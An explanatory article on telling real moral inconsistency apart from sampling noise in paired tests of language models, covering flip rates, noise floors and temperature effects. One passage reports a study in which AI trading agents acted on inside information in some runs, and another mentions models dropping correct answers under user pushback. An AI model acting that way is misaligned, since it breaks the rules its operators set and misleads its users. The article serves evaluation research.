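# Separating moral inconsistency from sampling noise in language model tests

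## What is a paired moral test, and what can a change of verdict mean?

A paired moral test checks whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, applies a moral principle evenly. The tester writes two cases that differ only in a feature the principle treats as irrelevant, gives each to the same model as a text prompt, and compares the replies. People ask these models for moral advice, so researchers want to know whether the advice depends on things it should not. Different answers to the two cases can mean that the model is morally inconsistent. They can also be due to chance, because a model's output is partly random and can vary even when the same case is repeated.

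Maria works in a shop and knows that a colleague took $200 from the till. A tester asks a model whether she should report the colleague, using two versions of the case that are identical except that the theft happened on a Monday in one and on a Thursday in the other. The model's reply may run to several paragraphs about loyalty and evidence, but the tester records only the verdict, which is the categorical moral judgment read from one response, either "report" or "do not report". Reasonable people disagree about whether Maria should report, but few would think the answer depends on the weekday, and we assume from here on that it doesn't.

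A real test uses many pairs, often hundreds or thousands. Its result is summarized as a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two recorded verdicts differ. If 12 out of 100 pairs have one "report" verdict and one "do not report" verdict, the flip rate is 12%.

### Testing without an answer key

The method is appealing because nobody has to know the right answer. Software engineers have used the same idea since 1998, under the name metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that the tester specifies how the outputs should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way, rather than what the correct output is. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) writes the rule as an implication, $R_i \Rightarrow R_o$, meaning that if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must also be related in a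 certain way. For Maria, the input relation is "same case, different weekday" and the output relation is "same verdict". *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a toolkit called CheckList for testing language software, calls this kind of check an invariance test. One of its examples swaps the place names in a sentence and expects the program to classify the sentence's sentiment the same way.

Paired tests suit morality well because few moral questions have an answer key. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 scored verdicts against a reference answer. They object that reasonable people disagree on most moral questions of any complexity, so those questions have no reference answer. Among other things, they would instead ask that a model be consistent across morally similar situations, which helps people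 predict what it will do.

They also count 28 papers that measure consistency "across similar scenarios or repeated queries", which are two different measurements. The first compares a model's answers to the Monday and Thursday versions of a scenario. The second compares its answers when the Monday version is repeated, and a model can fail that check even if it treats the two weekdays the same.

### One response is one draw

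A language model can reply differently to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this as the unsurprising reason why ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Setting it to zero is meant to remove the randomness, though in practice some variation remains. Early picks also influence later ones. A reply to Maria's case that opens with "Yes" will probably go on to argue for reporting, while one that opens with "It depends" could argue for or against it.

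So the prompt and its settings do not fix a verdict. They fix a distribution of verdicts. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, made this precise. Many different replies come to the same thing ("She should report it", "Yes, tell the manager"), so they add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to one action:

$$p(\text{report} \mid x) = \sum_{s \,\in\, c(\text{report})} p(s \mid x)$$

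Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is a possible reply, and $c(\text{report})$ is the set of all replies that amount to "report". They call the result action likelihood. A plainer name is verdict probability, the chance that a model gives a certain verdict to a fixed prompt under fixed settings. Suppose it is 0.8 for "report" in the Monday case. Then a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of seeing "report" and a 20% chance of seeing "do not report" (leaving aside replies that refuse to choose). Both verdicts are draws from the same distribution, so it would be wrong to treat one as the model's real verdict and the other as a slip.

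A run is one response to a prompt, produced with no earlier responses in the model's context. If the Thursday case followed the Monday case in a single conversation, the input for the second answer would include the first, and the test would partly measure whether the model sticks to what it has already written. Scherrer and colleagues therefore reset the context for every question when they gave their 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models.

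The settings have to stay fixed too. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models with and without written reasoning before the answer, and took the majority verdict of three runs in each mode. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. With only three runs per mode, some of those changes may be due to chance, but it is safer to treat a model's two modes as separate distributions.

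### Where a changed verdict can come from

Suppose a model answers "report" in the Monday case and "do not report" in the Thursday case. The simplest explanation is sampling noise, which is variation between runs of the same prompt under the same settings. To measure it, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran 2,939 unedited dilemmas three times each. The dilemmas came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The three verdicts differed in 3.9% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3.

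One edit in that study is close to the Maria pair. It changes a single morally irrelevant detail, such as the location, the weather or the time of day. Together with two other small edits (dropping a sentence, adding a pointless one), it flipped 7.5% of verdicts across four models. That rate is within the range of disagreement the models showed with no edit at all, and the flips went in each direction about equally often. Noise may not explain every flip, though, because GPT-4.1 flipped 7.3% of its verdicts under these edits and far fewer without them. Still, anyone who saw only the 7.5% might well have attributed all of it to moral inconsistency.

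A model may also change its answer simply because the text was edited. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, the answer changed in 14.1%, so the first figure alone does not show an effect of gender. They argue that nobody can change only the gender, or only the weekday. The model receives only text, and replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" changes both a fact in the story and a string of characters with its own associations. Such reactions need not be random. Scherrer and colleagues found that some small, early OpenAI models answered each form of a question confidently but gave different answers to different forms, for instance when the two options were swapped. Rerunning the same prompt would have made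 those models look consistent.

The tester is looking for a systematic shift, which is a difference in verdict probability between the two cases of a pair that is caused by the varied feature. On a single pair of texts, a reaction to wording can look like such a shift because it also changes the verdict probability. If a model gives the verdict "report" with probability 0.9 for Monday thefts and 0.4 for Thursday thefts, however the tester phrases the story, it is applying different standards to the two days. Principled inconsistency means only this kind of repeatable failure to apply a principle alike to like cases. A model whose verdicts vary equally on both versions of Maria's case may be a poor adviser, but it isn't inconsistent in this sense.

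Shifts with this kind of direction do occur. Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias when they applied their paraphrase comparison to a task in which models guess people's occupations from short biographies. Guessing an occupation is not a moral verdict, but the result shows that some effects remain after the comparison with paraphrases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which is closer to Maria's case, added emotionally charged but irrelevant images and stories to existing moral tests. The additions moved the models' judgments by 30% or more in some cases, including some where the right answer was clear. This is a good candidate for a systematic shift, but attributing it to emotion would require knowing how far an emotionally neutral insertion of the same length moves the judgments.

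The last possibility is that the model's verdict never changed and the tester misread it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gives an example. A second language model graded trivia answers as CORRECT or INCORRECT (two further labels covered retracted and unclear answers), and a small program then extracted the grade by first checking whether the text contained "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program read both grades as CORRECT. The first batch of 200 grades therefore had 190 CORRECT and no INCORRECT, and a very small model appeared to have answered every question correctly at the first attempt. The researchers noticed the bug because they had read some of the transcripts and seen wrong answers in them.

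Maria's case has the same problem, because "do not report" contains "report". A program that looks for "report" first will record that verdict every time and produce a flip rate of zero, so misreading can hide changed verdicts as well as create false ones. Careful human readers can also disagree, because some replies have no single verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models reply in free text, two people sorted 100 of the replies into five verdicts and agreed on only 66.1% of them. The sample deliberately over-represented ambiguous replies, and agreement rose to 88.7% when the two people's verdicts were compared only on whether the reply blamed the narrator.

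### One pair, four invented models

The table shows four made-up models that could each produce "report" for Monday and "do not report" for Thursday when each case is run once. The middle columns give the true probabilities of "report". The reworded versions tell the same story in different sentences.

| Model | Monday | Thursday | Monday, reworded | Thursday, reworded | Chance of recording this result |
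| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: sampling noise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| B: reaction to wording | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| C: systematic shift | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| D: misread verdicts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.21 |

The last column is the chance of recording "report" on Monday times the chance of recording "do not report" on Thursday, so for model A it is 0.6 × 0.4. Model D always recommends reporting, but in three replies out of ten it writes something like "Maria should not hesitate to report this", and the tester's program records any reply containing "not" as "do not report".

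None of the four chances is small enough to rule out its model. The result is a little over twice as likely under model C as under model A, which is weak evidence for C over A. It is equally likely under models B and C, so it gives no evidence for choosing between them. The single-response test can also miss a real inconsistency. Model C applies different standards to the two thefts, yet it gives matching verdicts 42% of the time, so a tester who asked once about each day would often pass it as consistent.

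Running the same two prompts more times would help with some of these cases. After fifty runs of each, model A would answer "report" about 60% of the time in both cases, and the apparent weekday effect would disappear. Models B and C would still answer "report" about 90% of the time in one case and 40% in the other, however many runs the tester did, and only the reworded versions distinguish the two models. Model D would answer "report" about 70% of the time for both days, which would look like another case of sampling noise until someone read the replies.

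A change of verdict can be due to chance even when there is a plausible explanation for it. For example, Thursday is close to the weekend, and the model may have picked up a more forgiving tone from text about the end of the week. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports a pattern that also had a plausible explanation but disappeared with more data. In a pilot on 50 questions, a simulated user challenged a model that had answered correctly, and the model sometimes dropped its answer without offering another. All five times this happened, the challenge was of one type, out of 24 challenges of that type and 72 of the others. The pattern passed a significance test, and the wording of the challenge ("Could you double-check?") suggested a mechanism. With more data on the same model, there were nine cases among 636, spread over three types. The researchers had set the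 temperature to zero, so the luck was in which questions the pilot happened to include. An explanation about Thursdays based on one pair of responses has far less evidence to support it than the pilot's pattern had.

Some published studies collect only one response per prompt. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, defined moral consistency as following equivalent rules of thumb in semantically similar scenarios, and scored each model on one answer to each of five paraphrases of a question. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, wrote three differently framed queries for each scenario and school of ethics, collected one response to each from three fairly small models, and had AI agents and human annotators translate the responses into formal logic. They then compared the three sets of statements pair by pair and found contradiction rates as high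 as 78%. Any of the contradictions could have come from random sampling, the new framing or the translation into logic, although they present the design as isolating genuine inconsistency in the models' reasoning. A large part of the 78% may well be systematic, but with one response per query we can't tell how much.

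## How many changed verdicts would chance alone produce?

A tester can use the verdict probabilities to calculate how many flips to expect from chance alone, and can use the same algebra to work out which extra runs are needed.

### The expected flip rate

Suppose a model answers "report" with probability $p$ in Maria's Monday case and with probability $q$ in the Thursday case. The tester runs each case once, and the runs are independent, so the outcome of one has no effect on the other. The verdicts can differ in two ways. The model can answer "report" for Monday and "do not report" for Thursday, with probability $p(1-q)$, or the reverse, with probability $q(1-p)$. The expected flip rate is the sum:

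$$P(\text{flip}) = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

If the weekday makes no difference to the model, then $q = p$ and the formula becomes $2p(1-p)$. This is also the re-run disagreement, the share of verdicts that differ when the tester runs the same prompt again. Researchers often call it the noise floor.

| Probability of "report" in both cases | Expected flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 18% |
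| 0.8 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

If a model gives the same verdict nine times out of ten, two runs of it will disagree almost one time in five.

Psychologists have the same problem with people, who often change their answer when asked the same question twice. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, studied choices between two gambles where one is plainly better because its chance of winning at least a given sum is never lower and, for some sums, is higher. They assume that a person has a true preference and reports the wrong one with probability $e$, so two answers to the same problem differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. If 32% of pairs of repeated answers differ, $e$ is 0.2.

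Two invented people illustrate the method. Each answers 40 such questions, in 20 blocks of two. Jane picks the worse gamble 13 times, or 33% of the time. Her two answers disagree in 9 of the 20 blocks, which implies an error rate of about 0.34. At that rate, she would pick the worse gamble twice in about two blocks by error alone. She does so in exactly two, so she may never prefer it. Joe picks the worse gamble 12 times, but his two answers disagree in only four blocks, which implies an error rate of about 0.11. At that rate, he would pick the worse gamble twice in about one block in 80, but he does so in 4 of 20. Error therefore can't explain Joe's choices, even though he picks the worse gamble less often than Jane. Error also didn't explain the results of the real experiments, in which 67 of 102 students picked the worse gamble twice in a block more often than they picked the better one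 twice.

The formula also assumes that the model does not change between runs. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares fourteen models and reports a noise floor of 5.37%, the share of model and query combinations (221 of 4,116) that gave a different result on a second run. The paper acknowledges that two runs cannot rule out a problem that affected one whole run. If the service that connects to the models had malfunctioned during one run, the extra changed results would have looked like ordinary noise. A tester can reduce this risk by sending the Monday prompts, the Thursday prompts and the repeats in a random order.

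### Noise plus squared shift

When $p$ and $q$ differ, the expected flip rate splits into a part due to noise and a part due to the shift:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p(1-p) + q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Multiplying out both sides proves the identity. The left side is $p + q - 2pq$. The right side is $p - p^2 + q - q^2 + p^2 - 2pq + q^2$, which equals the left side once the squares cancel.

The terms $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$ are the noise in each case. Their sum is the average of the two re-run disagreement rates, $2p(1-p)$ and $2q(1-q)$. The excess flip rate is the flip rate minus that average, which leaves $(p-q)^2$, the square of the systematic shift.

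If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the expected flip rate is $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$. The noise is $0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33$, and the squared shift is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Noise therefore accounts for 33 of the 42 percentage points, even though the model clearly treats the two days differently.

Squaring also makes the shift look smaller than it is. A shift of 0.3 adds 9 percentage points to the flip rate, and a shift of 0.1 adds 1. For one pair, the square root of the excess is the size of the shift. Over many pairs it is only a kind of average, because an excess of 9 points could mean that every pair shifts by 0.3, or that 9 pairs in 100 reverse completely and the rest do not move. Squaring also removes the direction of the shift. Comparing the overall share of "report" verdicts on the two days shows the net direction, but shifts in opposite directions cancel.

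The identity applies a standard result in statistics. For squared error, which is where James (2003) starts in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, the expected squared difference between a prediction and an outcome is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their means. If "report" counts as 1 and "do not report" as 0, the squared difference is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they match, so its average is the flip rate. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, applied this kind of decomposition to classifiers, programs that sort items into categories.

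James objects to their version because a classifier only has to pick the likeliest category and need not reproduce the probabilities. He would compare the most probable answers. By that standard, the model with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$ has no bias, since "report" is its most probable verdict on both days, and all 42 points are due to randomness. I think the objection is weaker for moral advice, because people who ask for it usually ask once. Someone with the Thursday case is four times as likely to be told "do not report" as someone with the Monday case, and the squared shift reflects that difference.

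### Why each case needs two runs

One run of each case cannot separate the two parts. An expected flip rate of 42% fits $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, but it also fits $p = q = 0.7$, where there is no shift. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how changes to a prompt affect models' scores, has the same limitation. Its main analysis does not separate run-to-run variation from the effect of the prompt, so the researchers interpret their estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper bound.

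Both cases need re-runs, because re-running only one can give the wrong excess. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the re-run disagreement is 18% for Monday and 48% for Thursday. Subtracting only Monday's rate from the 42% disagreement between the cases gives an excess of 24 points, and subtracting only Thursday's gives minus 6, when the correct excess is 9. In general, re-running one case estimates $(q-p)(1-2p)$, where $p$ belongs to the re-run case and $q$ to the other. This is zero when there is no shift, but it can also be zero or negative when there is one.

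In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) use a one-sided version. They asked models to judge whether an AI agent's recorded behavior complied with a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. They ran the original prompt three times and each reworded prompt once. Their excess flip rate is the flip rate minus the disagreement among runs of the original prompt. It reached 9.1 points, which is good evidence that some of the models react to wording, because chance alone should not produce a positive excess on average. But the excess is not a squared shift, so finding none for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol does not show that its verdict probabilities stayed the same.

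Two runs of each case on each day are enough for an unbiased estimate of $(p-q)^2$. The tester compares each Monday run with each Thursday run and takes the share of the four comparisons that differ, which has an expected value of $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Next the tester checks whether the two Monday runs differ from each other, does the same for Thursday, and averages the two results, which gives an expected value of $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. By the identity, the first figure minus the second has an expected value of exactly $(p-q)^2$. No smaller design can achieve this, because $(p-q)^2$ contains $q^2$, and with a single Thursday run the expected value of any statistic is at most linear in $q$.

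For any one pair the estimate is very crude. It equals 1 if the model gives one verdict in both Monday runs and the other verdict in both Thursday runs, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ if its verdicts are split on both days, and 0 otherwise. It becomes informative only as an average over many pairs, and the tester must keep the negative values, since they offset the pairs that happened to look like complete reversals. (How many pairs that takes is a question for the significance tests discussed later.)

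Estimating $p$ and $q$ by the observed shares of "report" in $K$ runs of each case, then squaring the difference, overstates the squared shift by $[p(1-p) + q(1-q)]/K$ on average. With one run of each case, this estimate is the flip rate. Kohavi and Wolpert warned that naive estimates of this kind are biased. Adding more pairs does not remove the bias, because the estimate is too high on average for every pair. The error can be large. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated how much the true difference between two models varied across 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without correcting for the small number of answers, the estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

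Re-runs still cannot rule out a reaction to wording, and Yang and colleagues use them only as a supplement to their comparison with paraphrases.

### The floor must match the comparison

Researchers measure the noise floor in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. Suppose a model answers "report" with probability $p$ each time it gets a certain prompt. Two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Three runs all agree with probability $p^3 + (1-p)^3$, so they fail to agree with probability $3p(1-p)$, which is 1.5 times as high as for two runs.

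Some testers take the majority verdict of three runs as a reference and compare a fresh run with it. For $p = 0.9$, the majority verdict is "report" with probability $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$. The fresh run differs from the majority with probability $0.972 \times 0.1 + 0.028 \times 0.9$, or about 0.12. This is lower than the two-run figure because a majority verdict is less noisy than a single run.

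| What counts as disagreement | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three runs are not unanimous | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Two runs differ | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| A fresh run departs from the majority of three | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

A flip rate based on one run of each case needs to be compared with the two-run floor. The three-run floor can hide a real shift. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, it averages 49.5% over the two cases, which is more than the flip rate of 42%. The majority floor can suggest a shift where there is none, leaving an excess of about 6 points when $p = q = 0.9$. The share of cases without unanimity also grows with the number of runs, reaching 65% with ten runs at $p = 0.9$.

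Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit dilemmas has a mismatch of this kind. They counted a flip when the verdict on an edited dilemma differed from the most common verdict in three runs of the original, but their noise floor is the share of dilemmas in which the three runs were not unanimous. With only two possible verdicts, a floor that matched the flip measure would be between one third and two thirds of that share. For DeepSeek V3, it would fall from 13.4% to between 4.5% and 9%, and the model's flip rate under small, morally irrelevant edits was 8.2%. The study allowed five verdicts, so this correction is only approximate, but it makes their conclusion that such flips are largely within the noise floor less secure.

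*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) matches its noise floor more closely to the effect it tests. It measures how often models change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are reordered, and both its repeat disagreement and its reorder disagreement compare two calls on each item. But it repeats only the original order, so its floor still covers noise in only one of the two orders. Weng and colleagues also use a two-run floor, counting disagreements among the three possible pairs of re-runs. However, they take the majority of those re-runs as each item's "anchor verdict", and a flip counted against that anchor would need the lower, majority floor.

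### Averages over many pairs

The noise floor of a whole test is the average of $2p(1-p)$ over its pairs, which can be very different from $2p(1-p)$ at the average $p$. For example, suppose a test has 100 pairs with no shift in any of them. In 90 pairs the model answers "report" with probability 0.99, and in the other ten it is evenly split. The 90 clear pairs produce 1.8 flips on average and the ten even ones produce 5, so a tenth of the pairs produces almost three quarters of the 6.8 expected chance flips. Applying the formula to the average $p$ of 0.941 would give 11 flips. If the probability of "report" were 0.01 instead of 0.99 in half of the clear pairs, the average $p$ would be 0.5 and the formula would give 50 flips, although the expected total would still be 6.8.

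The share of verdicts that chance alone would change depends on how the model's probabilities are spread across questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a case where $p$, the probability of a correct answer, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of $p(1-p)$ is then 1/6, so two runs disagree on a third of the questions. Wang found that real benchmarks fit a more polarized distribution, with more probabilities near 0 or 1. Under that distribution, two runs of a model with 50% accuracy would differ in correctness on only a quarter of the questions. Those benchmarks test right and wrong answers, and the probabilities for moral verdicts may be spread differently.

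*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows that repeated verdicts can vary much more on some questions than on others. Two OpenAI models each chose the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. The mean "flip rate" was 13.3% for one model and 13.9% for the other, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Each model had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions, while the verdict never changed on eight questions for one model and ten for the other. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so order may have caused some of this variation.

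Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of trials that went against the majority verdict, which differs from the rate at which two runs disagree. At $p = 0.9$, the flip rate is 10%, but two runs would disagree 18% of the time. The paper's estimate that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a re-run is therefore probably too low, and the true figure could be nearly twice as high.

Chance flips are more common in ambiguous cases, so finding more flips there doesn't by itself show that edits caused them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of their dilemmas 15 times each and found that the verdict changed more often after an edit if it already varied between runs. The predicted chance of a flip was 15–25% for dilemmas with little variation and 35–55% for those with a lot. They conclude that the edits tip ambiguous cases toward one verdict or another. Some edits may do so, but a similar pattern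 would appear even if the edits had no effect.

Testers should study both near-even cases and cases where the model is nearly certain. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models. Each replay had a user push back against an answer, and they compared it with a control that left out the user's line. The pushback had several times more effect where a model was close to evenly split. Yet where the total effect was largest, about half of it came from items on which the model had been certain. A flip on such an item is also better evidence of a shift, because at $p = 0.99$ chance alone produces a flip in only 2% of pairs.

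## Does setting the temperature to zero remove the randomness?

Many testers set the temperature to zero and run each case once. If a model always gave the same verdict to the same prompt, the re-run disagreement would be zero, and every flip would come from the difference between the two cases. However, commercial models can still give different verdicts to the same prompt at temperature zero, and many of the newest ones don't let users set the temperature. Even when the setting does remove the randomness, it changes the verdict probabilities, so the test doesn't show how the model treats the two cases at the temperature people use.

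### How temperature changes a one-token verdict

The model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, its logit. The software converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which $T$ is the temperature:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the software uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature stretches the differences between the scores, and a higher one shrinks them. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$ because it would divide by zero, but the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1 as $T$ approaches 0. Software therefore treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

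Suppose the tester asks whether Maria should report her colleague and allows only "Yes" or "No", each of which is a single token. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum in the formula, and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{P_T(\text{Yes})}{P_T(\text{No})} = \frac{z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}}{T}$$

The temperature divides the log-odds. If the probability of "Yes" is 0.6 at $T = 1$, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. At $T = 0.1$ the odds are $1.5^{10}$, about 58, which is a probability of 0.98. Likewise, a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.02. A model with a probability of 0.6 for the Monday theft and 0.4 for the Thursday theft at $T = 1$ has a gap of 20 percentage points, which grows to 97 at $T = 0.1$. Its excess flip rate, the square of the gap, rises from 4 points to 93.

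Lowering the temperature doesn't widen every gap. The table gives the gap between the two days, in percentage points, for three invented models. The column headings are the models' probabilities of "Yes" at $T = 1$.

| Temperature | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.95 and 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 38 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 97 | 12 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

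Greedy decoding shows only whether each case's probability is above or below one half. The first model's probabilities hardly differ between the two days, yet under greedy decoding its answer flips every time. The third model's answer never flips, although at $T = 1$ the Thursday case is nine times as likely to get a "No" as the Monday case.

The greedy flip rate of a whole test therefore depends heavily on how many pairs have probabilities close to one half. Suppose the weekday moves every probability by 0.1. The greedy answer flips only in pairs whose two probabilities fall on opposite sides of one half. That is about one pair in ten if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but it may be almost none if the model is nearly certain about most cases.

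Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. In his example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With one run per question, variation in the model's answers contributes 1/6 to the variance of the score, and differences in difficulty between questions contribute 1/12. Averaging many runs of each question removes the 1/6. Setting the temperature to zero removes it too, but also turns every probability into 0 or 1, which raises the 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is therefore still 1/4, and re-running the questions can no longer reduce it.

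Greedy decoding can also bias the score. In Miller's second example, the probabilities run from 1/3 to 1 and average 2/3, but three quarters of them are above one half, so the greedy score is 3/4. He makes an exception for testers who want to study the model at the lower temperature. If a company runs an advice service at temperature zero, a paired test at temperature zero is the right one for it.

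### When the model reasons before its verdict

The rule for log-odds breaks down when the model writes anything before the verdict. The temperature then affects every token of the reasoning as well, and the verdict probability is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

$$P_T(\text{report}) = \sum_r P_T(r)\, P_T(\text{report} \mid r)$$

Suppose that at $T = 1$ a model opens its reply to Maria's case with "Yes" 40% of the time and "It depends" 60% of the time. It always ends with "report" after "Yes", and does so 45% of the time after "It depends". The probability of "report" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.67. At $T = 0.1$ this probability falls to about 0.13, because the model opens with "It depends" 98% of the time and then chooses "report" only 12% of the time. Applying the one-token rule to 0.67 would wrongly predict more than 0.99. Greedy decoding would never give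 "report", even though it is the more common verdict at $T = 1$.

Researchers at the Aithos Foundation measured how much temperature matters in a case with moral stakes. They used a published scenario in which an AI stock-trading agent can break the rules by acting on inside information, and ran each model through it 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) first reported the results, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gives fuller figures.

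DeepSeek V3.1 traded on inside information in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6, and the rate fell again at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% at zero to about 30% at 0.7 and above. Mistral Small 3.2 did it in 59% to 76% of runs, with a slight decline as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. A tester who used only temperature zero would have concluded that DeepSeek V3.1 rarely trades on inside information, even though it did so in about half of the runs at 0.6.

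Henselmans and Prinzhorn suggest that randomness sometimes helps a model like Mistral escape a path toward a harmful response. A simpler explanation, based on the softmax formula, is that raising the temperature moves any majority choice toward an even split. The DeepSeek curve is harder to explain this way because the rate climbs and then falls. In a choice between two tokens, the rarer one becomes steadily more common as the temperature rises and never passes 50%. The temperature was therefore probably also changing the text that led up to the decision.

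### How much variation should 300 runs show?

Libert and colleagues also repeated the 300 runs six times at a fixed temperature. The violation rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between repeats, and it varied at least as much at temperature zero as at higher settings. They conclude that setting the temperature to zero does not make a test reproducible.

Chance alone would produce some of that variation. If runs are independent and each has probability $p$ of a violation, the rate in 300 runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/300}$, which is 2.9 points for $p = 0.5$ and 1.3 points for $p = 0.05$. The highest and lowest of six such rates differ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, or 7.3 points for $p = 0.5$ and 3.2 for $p = 0.05$. Libert and colleagues don't define their measure of variability. If it is the difference between the highest and lowest rate, binomial sampling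 explains most of it. If it is a standard deviation, 3 to 10 points is more than independent runs would produce at any $p$.

At temperature zero, even the binomial amount of variation between runs is surprising. Greedy decoding with fixed token probabilities would produce the same response all 300 times, so every violation rate would be 0% or 100%, with no difference between repeats. DeepSeek's rate was 5.3%, or about 16 violations in 300 runs, so each run was in effect still a draw from a distribution.

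If results varied between repeats by more than the binomial amount, runs within one repeat would have something in common, such as the server load or the model version, and 300 runs would carry less information than 300 independent draws. With $p = 0.5$ and a standard deviation of 5 points between repeats, the variance would be three times the binomial value, and the 300 runs would carry only as much information as about 100 independent draws.

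### Why models vary at temperature zero

The main cause is that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Computers round their intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. The order of addition depends on the size of the batch, so a prompt's logits can depend slightly on how busy the service is. If the two highest logits are almost equal, this can change which token greedy decoding selects, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

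Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. Chugh reports that the test used temperature zero and that all the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

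Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens must be for batching to change which one ranks first. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each text alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 steps. Batching changed the top token at 62 steps, or 0.19%, while repeating the run alone never changed it. In all 62 cases the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart, so the split between those two tokens was closer than 51.3% to 48.7%. The limit depends on numerical precision. In a coarser format, bfloat16, batching sometimes moved the difference between the logits by 0.375, enough to reverse a split of 59% to 41%. In a finer 32-bit format, no top token changed.

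A change at one step in 500 adds up over a long reply. Without the remedy that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty were testing, 53.8% of a model's answers to school mathematics problems differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes. They also found that one model's results didn't depend on the batch for texts of 512 tokens, but did for texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16. A tester who checked only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that the model was deterministic.

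The variation that remains at temperature zero is greatest where sampling noise is also greatest. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tracked token probabilities across repeated runs of four models in changing batches. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Temperature zero is therefore least dependable in the ambiguous moral cases that testers often choose.

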